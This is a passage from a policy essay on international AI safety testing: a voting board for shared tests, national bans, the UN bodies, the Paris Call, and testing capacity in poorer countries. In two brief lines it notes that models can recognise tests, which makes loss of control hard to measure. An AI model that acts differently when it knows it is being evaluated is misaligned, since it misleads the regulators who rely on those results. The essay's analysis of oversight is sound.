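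Each country could write its own secret set of the most dangerous questions to a common specification. All the laboratories could also run a shared set of harmless questions to check that they score answers the same way. Trager and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for standards, in which a country could recommend a standard without revealing the technical reason for it. This would be better than making no recommendation, though other members would find it less persuasive than one with the reason included.

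The board could have 15 seats, five for the countries with the most advanced AI and ten for countries that the other members elect. The International Atomic Energy Agency already reserves board seats for the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology. A new test would need votes from three of the five leading AI countries and six of the ten elected countries, so no single country would have a veto and the leading countries couldn't impose a test on everyone else. Companies would advise because they have much of the expertise, but they wouldn't vote because the tests would apply to their own products.

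The founding agreement should contain only the aims and procedures, and the tests should go in an annex that the board can change. Each test could expire after a year unless the board renewed it, so someone would have to check each year whether models had learned to recognise it or had all reached the top score. Aviation has a useful rule for changing standards, under which the ICAO's council can adopt a technical standard by a two-thirds vote and the standard takes effect unless most member states object.

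A country could refuse the chatbot under its own rules without other members' approval, because the core results wouldn't give the developer a right to sell it. India, for example, could reject it for missing heart attacks when users describe their symptoms in Hindi. If India instead doubted the core results, it could suspend the chatbot at once, send the other members its evidence and ask a laboratory in a third country to repeat the test within, say, 30 days. Britain was able to act this quickly in 2015, when it stopped flights to and from the Egyptian airport of Sharm el-Sheikh without waiting for an international body to agree, after an airliner that had taken off from there crashed.

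Governments could abuse this right by banning products just to protect their own companies. The agreement should therefore require them to publish a reason for each ban and apply it equally to domestic products. A government could still invent a respectable reason, but it would have to ban any of its own companies' products that the reason also covered.

### Is the core political too?

Deciding which dangers count as severe is a political choice. In July 2026 two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, asked the UN for an approach to AI led by the Global South and based on rights, development and environmental limits (APC, *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*). Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons would do little for those aims. A government that worries most about unemployment or surveillance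 could reasonably ask why its concerns are treated as regional additions while Washington's are part of the common core.

The tests would also affect countries unequally. A strict core would be hardest for open models to meet, because their safeguards are easy to remove. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and poorer countries rely on them because they are cheap. Governments with skilled hackers may also not want a neutral laboratory to measure how well their country's models can hack.

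The best reply is that a question chosen for political reasons can still get an honest answer. Whatever else they disagree about, China and the United States would both want to know whether a model had given a novice working instructions for a pathogen. Leaving that question out would also be a political choice, and a worse one. A core that covers only three dangers also leaves each country free to regulate jobs or surveillance as strictly as it likes.

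A common core works well for measurements but less well for limits. Testers can agree on how often a model broke into a computer, but deciding whether to restrict the model means weighing safety against the value of cheap, open AI. Poorer countries therefore need real votes on the safeguards. Loss of control is also harder to measure than the other two dangers because models can recognise tests, so a government could reasonably distrust the result.

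Cihon, Maas and Kemp suggest that the obstacle may be rivalry between states, which no voting rule can fix, rather than the lack of a suitable institution.

### What exists in late 2026

The UN has two new bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence for all countries, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets their governments discuss it. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue in July had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. This wider participation is a big advantage over the network of ten government evaluators, but neither UN body certifies models or can restrict their sale.

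Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and greater openness about serious incidents and near misses. Xinhua's Chinese-language report adds that he saw no single model that would suit every country. He wanted comparable evaluations, common terms and a stronger ability to test AI locally, which comes close to the layered design. The next day he asked the Security Council for common baselines for the most capable systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

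The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November, is more specific. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating the most capable models, according to the text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The framework would focus on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, almost the same list as the core above. Signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and to build a shared public repository. They are more cautious about incidents, and only "recognize the value" of classifying them in the same way.

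The list of signatories grew quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Dutch list of 10 November adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one company, Sakana AI. By 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

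The Paris Call's most important gaps are in who signed it and what signatories must do. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed by 10 November, although the American treasury secretary joined the discussions. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk. Companies promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate" and to comply with standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so weak national standards require little of them.

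| Part of the design | UN process | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tests for severe risks | Guterres has called for them | Signatories have promised a framework |
| Shared incident format | Guterres wants common terms | Signatories see value in one |
| Room for regional rules | Yes | Yes, through national standards |
| Board that can update tests | None | None |
| Consequence for staying out | None | None yet |

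In a video message to the Barbados summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they can enter a market. This resembles Trager and colleagues' trade rule but applies to companies, so OpenAI could qualify even if the United States never signed. The requirement would mean little, however, until the principles included a standard that a company could fail to meet.

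The United States seems to be moving toward self-regulation instead. In September President Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement based mainly on that approach, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain hopes to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Brazil, so even a modest agreement on testing there could matter more than another strong declaration without them.

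### What poorer countries would need

Regional additions are worth little to a country that can't test AI models. According to a brief the UN panel published on 22 November, models perform much worse in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, and can be less safe in them. The brief recommends that countries test in their own languages.

Much of this work needs people more than computers. Suppose Sierra Leone wants to test our chatbot in Krio with 600 realistic conversations, enough to reveal most faults that occur in one of every 200 conversations. If each conversation takes 20 minutes to write and two people each spend ten minutes judging the result, the work takes 400 hours, or ten weeks for one full-time employee. Five languages would take about a year. The model runs on the company's servers, so the testers need laptops, a nurse or doctor to advise them, and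 permission to send hundreds of test messages.

Testing open models or building speech tools takes more computing power. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of processors that several countries could share, and Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. Both are still proposals. Any funding should also cover salaries, because regulators need staff to write the tests they would run in a shared data centre.

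Testing whether an AI model can help someone make biological weapons requires rare specialists and tight security, so it makes little sense for every country to run these tests. Poorer countries could rely on the shared core for them, provided they can see the detailed results and ask for a repeat. The BRICS evaluation mechanism that Ramaphosa proposed could give them a second source of results.

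Under the proposal by Trager and colleagues, a government could also ask the international organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, but would keep the power to punish them. Aviation also offers a model for building local skills. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials on site, and France, Britain and Singapore provided courses.

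Finally, a small country needs a way to act on what it finds. Sierra Leone is a minor market, so a company might ignore its complaint or leave. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants governments to have a "kill switch" that cuts off access to a model in an emergency, and thinks it should be a condition of sale. Several small countries could put the same clause in their contracts, so that a company that refused it would lose them all as customers.
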